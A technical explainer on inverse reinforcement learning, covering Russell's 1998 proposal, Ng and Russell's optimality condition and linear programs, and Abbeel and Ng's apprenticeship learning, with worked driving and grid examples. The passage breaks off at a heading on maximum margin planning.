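# Inverse reinforcement learning from the 1998 proposal to posteriors over rewards, and how the posterior made deference to humans a formal question

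## The inverse question: what is this agent trying to achieve?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, a number that scores each situation the agent can land in, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, the algorithm is given the behaviour and infers the reward. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed the problem in 1998. Engineers have since used inverse reinforcement learning to teach a remote-controlled helicopter difficult manoeuvres from an expert pilot's flights, and to learn which routes drivers prefer.

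The first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), returned a single reward. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) replaced it with a probability distribution over rewards. Distributions of this kind later became part of formal models of a robot that serves a person without knowing exactly what the person wants.

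### From reward to behaviour

Most of this work describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. For example, an MDP of a woman's evening drive home from the office has five parts. The states are the situations she can be in: leaving the office, on a flowing motorway, in a motorway jam, on the back road, or at home. The actions are her options, and at the office she can choose the motorway or the back road. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. In this example, the motorway flows on 80% of evenings and jams on the other 20%. The reward function, R, assigns a number to each state, say 0 for the office, −1 for the flowing motorway, −6 for the jam, −3 for the back road and 10 for arriving home, where the process ends. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for every step she has to wait for it. With γ = 0.9,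 a reward of 10 one step away is worth 9 now.

"Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. Some writers assign rewards to pairs of states and actions, but Ramachandran and Amir assign them to states alone. They argue that an observer usually has little information about the worth of individual actions, and that a richer reward function would be prone to overfitting.

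A policy is a rule that gives the driver an action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward she can expect from there onwards if she follows it:

V(s) = expected value of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, starting from s₀ = s.

The Q-value of an action is the same kind of total, except that she takes the given action first and follows the policy afterwards. If T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, then

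Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′), summing over the possible next states s′.

In the example, every road leads home in one further step, so the flowing motorway has value −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, the jam 3 and the back road 6. At the office, the motorway has a Q-value of 0.9 × (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3) = 6.3 and the back road 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so she should take the motorway. In general, a policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, it picks an action whose Q-value under that policy is at least as high as any other action's.

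The forward problem is to find the behaviour given the reward. Policy iteration, a standard way to solve it, computes the value of a starting policy, switches to a better action wherever one has a higher Q-value, and repeats until nothing changes. It needs few rounds, but the computation in each round can grow with the cube of the number of states. This computation also matters for the inverse problem, because most methods for inferring a reward try many candidates and have to solve a forward problem for each.

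Now suppose that a neighbour knows the roads and the odds of a jam, and sees the woman take the motorway every evening, but does not know her reward function. If she is choosing optimally, the motorway's Q-value must be at least as high as the back road's. Both routes end at home, so the reward for arriving cancels and leaves

0.8 R(flowing) + 0.2 R(jam) ≥ R(back road).

The neighbour learns only this one inequality in three unknowns. Many rewards satisfy it, including a reward of zero everywhere. Ng and Russell called this ambiguity degeneracy.

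### Russell's proposal

Russell (1998) posed the inverse problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, at that year's conference on computational learning theory. Ramachandran and Amir later restated his definition as the task of determining the reward function that an agent is optimizing, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment.

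Each of the three givens helps the neighbour infer what the driver wants. Varied circumstances matter because a routine evening yields only the one inequality above, while watching the driver in snow or during a rail strike reveals more of her trade-offs. Her sensory inputs matter because a driver who joins a jam may not mind jams, or may have missed the traffic report. Without a model of the environment, the neighbour would not know what she gave up by not taking the back road. When the agent can see the whole state, as in an ordinary MDP, the first two givens merge into a record of states and actions, and the third becomes the transition probabilities. The definition also assumes that the agent is optimizing something, an assumption that much of the later work loosens.

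One motive for the proposal was scientific. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell's abstract with suggesting that the method could supply computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to write down by hand. A recent master's thesis by Zheng (2023) applies the method to wild vervet monkeys, treating both their reward and their discount factor as unknown. Ramachandran and Amir suggested that poker programs might play better against weak human opponents by learning how those people value money or particular hands.

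The other motive was practical. Ng and Russell wanted to build agents that learn skilled behaviour from an expert, which they called apprenticeship learning. A reward function that produces the right behaviour can be hard to write. Arora and Doshi give the example of a self-driving car that has to merge into heavy freeway traffic. A designer might give it +1 for an action that brings its speed closer to that of the car ahead and −1 for one that does the opposite. That covers one part of a good merge but ignores the distance to the car behind, so the designer has to add more terms and balance them against one another. Recordings of people merging are much easier to obtain than a reward function that gets this balance right.

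The standard of success differs between the two motives. A biologist who wants to know what the monkey values needs the right reward, but an engineer can accept a wrong one as long as the car drives well.

### Older forms of the question

Control engineers had asked a very similar question more than thirty years earlier. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) posed what he called the inverse problem of optimal control theory, which is to find all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. A control law is a policy in the vocabulary above, and a performance index corresponds to the reward, though it is usually a cost to minimize. Kalman gave a complete analysis only for the case where the system and the control law were linear and constant over time, the controller could measure every state variable, losses were quadratic, and there was a single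 control variable.

Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, applied the question to people, asking what criterion, if any, a human operator is optimizing. They asked because engineers could already compute the best control law for any performance index, but found it very hard to say which index they wanted, and in practice tried one after another until the result looked good. They also acknowledged that the inverse question has worthless answers, since any control system, even an unstable one, is "optimal" under some loss function. They therefore followed Kalman in admitting only stable systems whose states the controller could both steer and observe. Their computations on existing models of human operators were inconclusive, though some trends fitted the idea of an optimizing operator. Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues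 (1994), in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*, extended the treatment from Kalman's single control variable to the general case with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. They expressed the condition for optimality as a set of matrix constraints that a computer can check efficiently.

Economists have studied the same question since the 1980s, when John Rust and others began estimating people's preferences from sequences of their decisions, assuming that people look ahead and maximize expected discounted reward. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) lists studies of young men's careers and of firms deciding whether to pay the sunk costs of exporting. These models are also MDPs. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the two literatures and conclude that they developed independently but have the same goal and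 largely the same mathematics.

The 1998 proposal was more general than Kalman's problem because its definition did not require the environment to follow linear equations or the reward to be quadratic. Its formal advance over the economists' work was smaller, and it was new mostly in how the inferred preferences would be used. Economists used preferences to forecast what people would do under a new tax or subsidy and whether it would leave them better off. Russell addressed a machine learning audience, who could make the inferred reward the objective of another agent. The 1998 definition only stated the problem. Two years later, Ng and Russell cast it in terms of MDPs and supplied algorithms, which is probably why Rawat and Rust date the field from 2000.

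### Learning the reward or copying the policy

A learner that only has to act like the expert can treat every recorded state and action as a labelled example and fit a policy to the examples directly, which is called behavioural cloning. Cloning needs no reward and no assumption that the expert is optimizing anything. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) illustrates the difference with an expert who provides example routes through a city. A cloning program learns which way the expert turned at the junctions in the examples, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward that would make those routes good.

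Ng and Russell argued for the longer route on the grounds that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* repeats in its discussion of self-driving cars. A policy has to specify an action for every state, and in route planning it has to do so again for every destination. The reward may be a short list of weights on travel time, distance and hills that stays the same for every destination. In the helicopter work, the learned reward covered the pilot's preferences over 24 features of the flight. Rewards tend to be more succinct than policies, but no theorem guarantees it, and a learned reward can still be very large. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, which inferred travellers' route preferences for Google Maps, fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved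 the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

The stronger argument for learning the reward is that it transfers to new conditions. Suppose that roadworks raise the chance of a motorway jam from 20% to 70%. The driver's tastes have not changed, but the motorway's Q-value falls to 0.9 × (0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 3) = 4.05, below the back road's 5.4, so she switches. A program that had copied her policy would keep choosing the motorway, whereas one that had learned her reward would redo the calculation with the new odds and switch when she did. Arora and Doshi credit Russell's 1998 abstract with the argument that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward carries over and at worst needs extending to new states.

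Economists had their own version. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that models which only summarize past behaviour are a poor guide to what people will do once a government changes the rules. Denmark, for example, has long had some of the highest taxes on new cars in the world, and they have varied so little that past data could hardly show what a cut would do. In 2022, Gillingham, Rust and colleagues estimated car buyers' preferences under the high tax and then simulated lower ones. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could leave most Danes better off, raise total revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

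All of this holds for the true reward or one close enough to it. An inferred reward can match the behaviour perfectly and still fail to transfer. Suppose the neighbour had guessed −2 for the jam when the driver's true value is −6. The motorway is the better choice on ordinary evenings under either value, so her behaviour before the roadworks would not have revealed the mistake. Once jams become common, the motorway still has the higher Q-value under the wrong reward, 6.57 against 5.4, so the neighbour predicts that she will stay on it, and the prediction fails just as the copied policy did.

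In a 2018 experiment described by Rawat and Rust, Fu and colleagues trained a four-legged artificial "ant" to walk and then disabled two of its legs. An imitation method whose implicit reward depended on the original body's mechanics failed completely. A second method, designed to separate the reward from the mechanics, produced a reward that the ant could use to learn a new crawling gait. The advantage over copying therefore depends on how much of the reward can be determined from the behaviour.

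A neighbour who has watched only ordinary evenings has no good reason to choose between −2 and −6, and might do better to assign a probability to each. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after an observation is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by the probability of that observation if the hypothesis is true. The neighbour might start at even odds and then see the driver take the back road during the roadworks. If the driver would do that nine times in ten with a reward of −6 for the jam, and one time in ten with −2, the probability of −6 rises from one half to nine tenths.

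## The rewards that make a policy optimal, and how Ng and Russell chose among them

The inequality the neighbour learned from the driver's route is a simple case of a general result. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterizes every reward function that makes a given policy optimal in an MDP with finitely many states. Ng and Russell built three algorithms on this result. The first needs the complete policy and a list of the states, the second handles MDPs with too many states to list, and the third works from the agent's recorded behaviour.

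### The condition for optimality

Suppose an MDP has N states and rewards depend only on the state, so R is a column of N numbers. For each action a, P_a is an N-by-N matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that action a moves the agent from state i to state j, so each row adds up to 1. I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount factor. The observed policy is "always take action a1". This covers every deterministic policy, because we can rename the actions in each state so that a1 is whatever the agent does there.

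The value of a state under this policy is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever a1 leads. For all the states at once,

V = R + γP_a1 V, which rearranges to V = (I − γP_a1)^(-1) R.

The inverse exists because γ is below 1. It equals I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, and its entry in row i and column j is the expected discounted number of visits to state j for an agent that starts in state i. The formula therefore multiplies each state's reward by the expected discounted visits to that state and adds up the results.

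The policy is optimal exactly when no other action has a higher Q-value than a1 in any state. All the Q-values in a state include the same R(s), so it drops out of the comparison, a step that Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out line by line. What remains is P_a1 V ≥ P_a V in every row, which means that the states a1 leads to must be worth at least as much, on average, as the states any other action leads to. Substituting the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's theorem. The policy is optimal if and only if

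(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a1.

The left-hand side is a column of N numbers, each of which must be zero or more. The reward in an MDP with k actions must therefore satisfy N(k − 1) linear inequalities. If all of them hold strictly, the observed policy is the only optimal one.

### A two-state example

For example, an MDP might have two states, A and B, and two actions, one that leads to A from either state and one that leads to B. The agent always goes to B, so a1 is "go to B". With the states in the order A, B, both rows of P_a1 are (0, 1) and both rows of the other action's matrix are (1, 0). Subtracting the second matrix from the first gives (−1, 1) in both rows, so the condition becomes V(B) − V(A) ≥ 0.

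An agent that starts in B stays there and collects R(B) for ever, so V(B) = R(B)/(1 − γ). An agent that starts in A collects R(A) once and then moves to B, so V(A) = R(A) + γR(B)/(1 − γ). When V(A) is subtracted from V(B), the discount factor cancels and the condition becomes

R(B) ≥ R(A).

On a chart with R(A) on one axis and R(B) on the other, the rewards that fit the behaviour fill half the plane. The agent might value A at 5 and B at 6, or A at −100 and B at 0. Rewards of zero for both also fit, but then every policy is optimal. Fischer (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points out that any other constant reward has the same defect. The constant rewards form the line R(A) = R(B), which is the edge of the half-plane.

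An obvious repair is to require that the observed policy be the only optimal one. This excludes rewards under which another policy ties with it, but Vaidyanath notes in the review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it still allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero. If the reward for A is 0, "go to B" is uniquely optimal whether the reward for B is 0.001 or 1,000.

Some policies have no informative explanation. Suppose that the agent stays wherever it starts. Staying in A requires V(A) ≥ V(B), and staying in B requires V(B) ≥ V(A). The two values must be equal, so the reward must be the same in both states. A reward on states cannot penalize an action, so it cannot express the obvious explanation that moving is a nuisance.

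Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, prove a version of the theorem for rewards on pairs of states and actions, which can include a penalty for moving. The difference between the immediate rewards of the two actions no longer cancels, so the left-hand side of the condition now includes it. But any policy can now be made uniquely optimal by a reward of 1 for the action it chooses in each state and 0 for every other action. Such a reward only copies the policy, so it lacks the advantage that made rewards worth learning.

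*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) treats each of the N(k − 1) inequalities as a point in N-dimensional space. A reward R fits when all these points lie on one side of the flat surface through the origin perpendicular to R. If some such surface has every point strictly on one side, infinitely many rewards fit, even counting those that differ only in scale as one, and some of them make the policy strictly better than every alternative. If no surface does, as with the agent that stays put, at least one alternative action ties under every reward that fits. The paper also lists a case in which no nonzero reward fits, but this cannot happen when rewards are assigned to states, because a constant reward satisfies every inequality.

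### The linear program

The theorem narrows the set of rewards but gives no reason to select one of them. Ng and Russell added two preferences, which they described as heuristics. They wanted the observed policy to beat its rivals by a wide margin, and they wanted the rewards to be small and mostly zero, on the view that such a reward is simpler. For a known policy and a finite list of states, their first algorithm solves this problem:

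maximize Σ [Q(s, a1) − the highest Q(s, a) among the other actions] − λ Σ |R(s)|, with both sums over all states s,

subject to the optimality condition and −R_max ≤ R(s) ≤ R_max in every state.

The first sum adds up, over the states, how much the agent would lose by taking the next-best action once instead of following its policy. The number λ sets how heavily large rewards are penalized. Without the bound R_max, the problem would usually have no solution, because doubling every reward doubles the margin.

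This problem can be written as a linear program, in which the objective and constraints are all linear, and standard software solves very large linear programs efficiently. The maximum and the absolute values in the objective are not linear, but a standard technique replaces them with extra variables. Each state has a variable that may not exceed the gap to any of the other actions, so maximizing it raises it to the smallest gap, which is the gap to the next-best action. A similar variable replaces each absolute value.

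In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, the gap in each state is 0.9 × (R(B) − R(A)), so the two states together contribute 1.8 × (R(B) − R(A)). The program therefore maximizes

1.8 × (R(B) − R(A)) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|).

Raising R(B) above zero by one unit adds 1.8 to the margin and λ to the penalty. Lowering R(A) below zero by one unit does the same. When λ is below 1.8, both changes improve the objective until the rewards reach their bounds, so the solution is R(A) = −R_max and R(B) = R_max. When λ is above 1.8, neither change improves the objective, so the solution is zero for both states. At exactly 1.8, all rewards within the bounds with R(A) ≤ 0 ≤ R(B) are equally good. The published formula omits a common factor of γ from the margin, which would make the threshold 2 instead of 1.8 but change nothing else.

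This jump occurs in general because doubling every reward doubles the objective. If any reward makes the objective positive, the program scales that reward up until it reaches a bound. Otherwise, the best answer is zero. Fischer describes the resulting threshold λ₀, above which the reward is zero and below which it stays well away from zero. The recommended setting is a λ just below λ₀, which should give the simplest reward that is not zero everywhere.

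### How much of the answer comes from the heuristics

With R_max = 10 and λ = 1, the program returns −10 for A and 10 for B. It returns the same numbers whether the agent values the states at 5 and 6, at −100 and 0, or at zero each and goes to B out of habit. The behaviour shows only that B is worth at least as much as A. R_max sets the size of the difference, and the penalty makes the two values symmetric around zero.

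This does little harm when there are only two states. If an agent moves between A and B forever, its best policy depends only on which state has the higher reward, whatever the transition probabilities. But suppose we add a third state, C, and an action that leads to it from any state, and the agent still always goes to B. The condition for this policy to be optimal is then R(B) ≥ R(A) and R(B) ≥ R(C), so the behaviour gives no evidence about how A compares with C.

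Choi and Kim's margin adds up the gaps to all the other actions, whereas Ng and Russell's counts only the gap to the next best. Choi and Kim report that their sum works better, because the original may fail when several policies are optimal. For instance, if two actions in a state have identical effects, the gap to the next best is zero there under every reward, so that state contributes nothing to the original margin. The table gives the rewards that each rule selects in the three-state example, again with γ = 0.9 and R_max = 10.

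| λ | Ng and Russell's margin: R(A), R(B), R(C) | Choi and Kim's margin: R(A), R(B), R(C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10, 10, −10 | −10, 10, −10 |
| 2 | 0, 10, 0 | −10, 10, −10 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 10, 0 |
| 6 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The behaviour is identical in every row, so all the variation comes from λ and the definition of the margin. Every row also gives A and C equal rewards, although the agent never showed indifference between them. If its true rewards are 5 for A, 6 for B and −5 for C, and someone closes the way to B, the agent will go to A, but a robot that had adopted any reward in the table would have no preference between A and C.

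*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) instead chooses the reward that maximizes the gap in total reward between the expert and a policy known to be poor, such as one that picks actions at random. A reward of zero gives no gap, so the method no longer selects it. In the paper's numerical experiments, a small number of recordings of the poor policy was enough to recover a usable reward. In the three-state example, however, this rule still gives −10, 10 and −10, because pushing each reward to its bound widens the gap. Later work also proved that the answer from Ng and Russell's linear program is the most probable reward under a particular Bayesian model, so their heuristics can be read as assumptions about which rewards are likely before any behavior is observed.

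The margin has a practical weakness when the transition probabilities are estimates. Komanduru and Honorio generated thirty random MDPs with five states and five actions, and thirty with seven of each. They estimated the transitions from samples, computed a reward from the estimates, and checked whether that reward made the expert's policy optimal under the true transitions. The original linear program often failed this check. Their method replaces the maximized sum with a requirement that a1 beat every other action by at least 1 in every state, and it returns the smallest reward that meets the requirement. Its success rate reached almost 100% at about the number of samples given by their theory, a number that grows roughly with the square of the number of states.

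The likely reason is that the sum of margins can be large even when the margin in some state is zero, and a small error in the estimates is then enough to reverse the comparison in that state. The fixed requirement also rules out a reward of zero. However, it can be met only when some reward makes the policy strictly optimal. The experiments also used a discount factor of 0.1, so rewards beyond the next step hardly counted.

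### Too many states to list

A car's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so no program can hold a separate reward for each state. Ng and Russell's second algorithm describes the reward with a fixed number of features, which are measurable properties of a state:

R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s).

The features φ are chosen in advance, so the algorithm has to find only the weights α. (These weights are unrelated to the rationality parameter that later models also call α.) Because expectation is linear, the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of simpler values, V = α₁V₁ + … + α_dV_d, where V₁ is the value the policy would have if the first feature were the whole reward. The algorithm can estimate each Vᵢ once, and every comparison between two actions is then linear in the weights.

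The condition still has to hold in infinitely many states, so the algorithm checks it only in a large finite sample of them. The chosen features may also be too crude to express any nonzero reward that makes the policy optimal, so Ng and Russell allowed violations but penalized them. If x is the amount by which a1 beats another action, the score is x when x is positive and 2x when it is negative, so a shortfall lowers the score twice as much as an equal advantage raises it. The program scores a1 against the next-best action in each sampled state and maximizes the sum of these scores, with every weight between −1 and 1. The score is always the smaller of x and 2x, so the problem remains a linear program. The factor of 2 is another heuristic choice.

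### Learning from recordings

An observer usually has recordings of an agent's behaviour and no complete list of what it would do in every state. The third algorithm needs only the recordings, a way to simulate other policies from the same starting state, and a method that finds the best policy for any proposed reward. It goes back and forth between guessing a reward and looking for a policy that does better than the expert under the guess:

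1. Average the discounted feature totals over the expert's recordings. For any weights α, the weighted sum of these averages estimates the expert's value.
2. Start with one random policy and estimate its feature totals by simulation.
3. Solve a linear program for the weights, between −1 and 1, that maximize the expert's advantage over every policy found so far. Shortfalls again count double.
4. Find the best policy for the resulting reward, add it to the collection, and return to the third step.

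The loop ends when the user is satisfied with the reward.

Suppose that a learner scores a driver's Sunday outings on two features, traffic and scenery, with weights α₁ and α₂. Her recorded outings average 3 for traffic and 6 for scenery, and a random policy averages 5 and 4. Her advantage over the random policy is therefore −2α₁ + 2α₂, which is greatest at α₁ = −1 and α₂ = 1. The learner then looks for the best policy under these weights and finds one that averages 1.5 for traffic and 5 for scenery. This policy scores 3.5 and hers scores 3, so she cannot have been maximizing this reward.

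Her advantage over the new policy is 1.5α₁ + α₂, which is −0.5 at the current weights. The next linear program counts this shortfall double, so it moves the weight on traffic to −2/3, where she and the new policy tie. If shortfalls counted only once, her large advantage over the random policy would outweigh the small shortfall, and the program would keep the old weights. The loop would then stall on a reward under which the new policy does better than she does.

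Every round requires solving a complete forward problem. In the lecture *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) calls the algorithm not very practical or efficient, but an important first step. Four years after Ng and Russell published it, Abbeel and Ng kept the algorithm's loop but changed its goal from finding the reward to matching the expert's performance.

### The three demonstrations

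Ng and Russell tested each algorithm on a small simulated task. Shaz-5, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, describes the set-ups and re-implements them.

The first task is a 5 × 5 grid. An agent starts in the lower left corner and tries to reach the upper right, where the process ends. It chooses among the four compass directions, but 30% of the time it moves in a random direction instead. Only the goal square carries a reward. The first algorithm has to recover that reward from the optimal policy and the transition probabilities. The Gradient reproduces results in which the estimated reward becomes simpler as λ rises. In Shaz-5's re-implementation, the estimate closely approximated the true reward.

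In the second task, the mountain car, a car in a valley has an engine too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to rock back and forth to gain speed. The state is the car's position and velocity, both continuous. The true reward is −1 for every step until the car reaches the top. Ng and Russell let the inferred reward depend only on position, as a weighted sum of 26 bell-shaped functions spread along the track. Shaz-5 found that the result captured the structure of the true reward, and Fischer judges the original result to be very close to that reward.

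The third task is a continuous version of the grid, a square with sides of length 1 in which each action moves the agent 0.2 in the intended direction, plus some noise. The true reward is 1 inside a square in one corner, with sides of 0.2, and 0 elsewhere. Reaching that corner does not end the process, so the agent can stay and keep collecting the reward. The learner saw only sampled trajectories and represented the reward with two-dimensional bell-shaped functions. Shaz-5 reports reasonable solutions.

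These results show that the algorithms run and can find a sensible reward, but they are an easy test of the heuristics. In both grid tasks the true reward is zero almost everywhere, which is the kind of reward that the first algorithm's penalty selects. If the true reward had varied from square to square, it could have produced the same policy, and the penalty would have led the algorithm away from it. The experts were also simulated agents that acted optimally or very nearly so, which people seldom do.

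### When the expert is not optimal

The theorem assumes that the observed policy is optimal, so a single mistake by the agent can badly distort the inference. In the two-state example, suppose that the agent, starting from A, goes to B 99 times and stays in A once. If the learner treats every observed action as optimal, the 99 moves require R(B) ≥ R(A) and the one exception requires R(A) ≥ R(B). Only constant rewards satisfy both, so the learner loses everything it had learned from the other 99 observations. If the learner instead took the most frequent action as the policy and ignored the rest, it would draw the same conclusion from a split of 51 to 49 as from a split of 99 to 1.

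Consistent mistakes are worse, because they cannot be detected from the recorded behavior. Suppose the agent would much prefer A but does not know that any action leads there, so it always goes to B. The condition again yields R(B) ≥ R(A), but the true reward now lies outside the set of rewards that satisfy it. With λ = 1, the linear program returns 10 for B and −10 for A, the reverse of what the agent wants. A robot that acted on this reward would keep the agent away from the state it prefers.

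The double penalty in the second and third algorithms reduces the effect of an expert's mistake, because the algorithms can still choose a reward under which the expert falls short of optimal in some comparisons. But it does not distinguish a mistake from a poor set of features, and it does not model how often people err or which errors they tend to make. Fischer lists noise in the agent's sensors and decisions among the things this approach ignores.

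Vaidyanath reports that Ng and Russell wanted future methods to allow for noise in observations and in the choice of actions. For behaviour that was far from optimal overall, they suggested looking for rewards that explained it within particular regions of the state space.

Researchers are still extending the set-based approach to imperfect experts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) defines a set of feasible rewards for several demonstrators, none of whom has to be optimal. It proves that this set can only shrink as demonstrations accumulate, and it gives conditions for recovering the reward. It also tests the method in a grid world and in fine-tuning a language model. The method still needs separate strategies for choosing one reward from the remaining set.

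## Performing as well as an expert without recovering the reward

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that a learner can do almost as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own reward, without working out what that reward is. Like Ng and Russell's method for large problems, their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where w is the list of weights and φ(s) is the list of the state's features.

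### Why matching the features is enough

The feature expectations of a policy π, written μ(π), are the discounted feature totals that it accumulates on average. For the driver's Sunday outings they were 3 for traffic and 6 for scenery. If π_E is the expert's policy, the proof takes two lines:

V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π).

If μ(π) = μ(π_E), then V(π) = w·μ(π) = w·μ(π_E) = V(π_E), whatever w is.

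Degeneracy therefore does no harm here. Many weights may explain the expert's behaviour, but the two policies earn the same under all of them.

An approximate match gives approximately equal performance. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, two policies whose feature expectations are within a straight-line distance of ε have values that differ by at most ε.

### The algorithm

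Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for a policy, or a mixture of policies, whose feature expectations are close to the expert's. Like Ng and Russell's method for recorded behaviour, it alternates between guessing weights and finding the best policy under them. Ng and Russell added up the expert's advantages over the policies found so far, but Abbeel and Ng choose the weights that maximize the smallest advantage, t, subject to the squares of the weights adding up to at most 1. Their loop also has a definite stopping rule, ending once t is at most ε.

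Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its feature expectations, and t is the distance from the expert's point to the nearest mixture of the policies found so far. A mixture picks one of these policies at random at the start and follows it throughout, so its feature expectations are a weighted average of theirs. The algorithm can stop once t is at most ε because some mixture then performs within ε of the expert, and a standard optimization finds it.

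In the Sunday example, the random starting policy averages 5 for traffic and 4 for scenery. The first weights are about −0.71 for traffic and 0.71 for scenery, and t is 2.83. The best policy under these weights is the quiet outing from the earlier example, with totals of 1.5 and 5. Adding this policy reduces t to 1.37 and changes the weights to 0.27 and 0.96. Suppose the best policy under the new weights is a crowded trip to a famous viewpoint, with totals of 4.5 and 7. Choosing between the quiet outing and the viewpoint by a fair coin toss gives averages of exactly 3 and 6, so t falls to zero and the loop stops.

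The algorithm has now matched the driver's performance, but its last weights are wrong. Her totals lie halfway between those of the two outings, so any weights that score her above one outing score her below the other. Her behaviour can be optimal only if the two outings score the same, which requires weights in the ratio of −2 for traffic to 3 for scenery. The algorithm's last weights instead gave traffic a small positive weight.

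Choosing a policy by coin toss also never produces an outing like the expert's. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell object in *Learning to Search* that infinitely many mixtures can match the same feature totals while behaving very differently. As an alternative to mixing, Abbeel and Ng let the designer inspect the policies and choose one. Whatever the true reward weights, at least one policy in the collection performs within ε of the expert, and with k features the designer never has to inspect more than k + 1 policies.

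In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) showed how to turn any mixture of policies into a single policy with the same value. In each state, the new policy chooses each action in proportion to how often the mixture takes it there, with later visits discounted. This removes the need to pick a policy at random at the start, though the new policy may still choose actions at random.

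### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

The best policy under the current weights scores at least as high as the expert, so adding it brings the nearest mixture closer to the expert's point. With features between 0 and 1, Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds is at most of the order of

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k / ((1 − γ)ε)).

The recordings give only an estimate of the expert's feature expectations. To come within ε of the expert's performance with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have m recordings, where

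m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ).

Neither bound depends on the number of states, although the computation needed to solve the forward problem in each round does. The second bound is very conservative. With 64 features and γ = 0.99, it requires about 400,000 recordings to guarantee, with 95% probability, a shortfall of no more than 5% of the largest possible total reward.

If the features cannot express the true reward exactly, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error in any state. The guarantee also only compares the learner with the expert, so a poor expert may produce a poor learner. Syed and Schapire had already partly solved this by treating the problem as a two-player game. If the designer knows which features are good and which are bad, their method can sometimes do much better than the expert. The number of rounds it needs also grows with log k instead of k log k.

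### The grid world and the driving simulator

Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithm on a grid of 128 × 128 squares, divided into 64 regions of 16 × 16. Each region had its own feature, and about one region in ten carried a positive reward. The agent could move in four directions, but 30% of its actions failed and moved it at random. The expert followed the optimal policy.

The algorithm came close to the expert's performance after only a few recordings, far fewer than the alternatives needed. One alternative copied the expert's action in every state in the recordings and acted at random elsewhere. Two others learned a single rule for choosing actions in each region and never reached the expert's level, because the best action varies within a region. The comparison slightly favors the algorithm, because its score came from the best policy in its collection, and identifying that policy requires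 the true reward or a good judge.

The second test used a simulated motorway where the learner's car always travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than the rest of the traffic. It could steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded its lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, including some that involved hitting other cars on purpose. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and the researchers then chose a policy by inspection. The table gives the percentage of time that the demonstrator and the learned policy spent in collisions and in the right lane, along with the weight on collisions.

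| Style | Collisions: demonstrator, learner | Right lane: demonstrator, learner | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0, 0.01 | 59.8, 60.4 | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7, 13.3 | 47.0, 57.6 | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0, 0 | 70.6, 74.5 | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0, 5.7 | 29.1, 26.7 | 0.108 |
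| Middle lane, ignoring cars | 6.0, 5.4 | 0, 0 | 0.009 |

The learner roughly reproduced every style. The learned weights also mostly make sense, though the theory does not guarantee this. In the first style, the demonstrator preferred the middle lane to the left, but the learned weights were almost equal, at 0.0078 for the middle lane and 0.0077 for the left.

Feature matching still depends on someone choosing suitable features. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, have the program learn them during training. The program adjusts its policy to close the gap between its feature totals and the expert's, without a separate search for a reward. Given one demonstration for each of ten simulated control tasks, with no record of the expert's actions, its average score was 16% higher than that of competing methods.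 The method has a weaker guarantee, because nothing ensures that the learned features can express the expert's reward.

### Maximum margin planning

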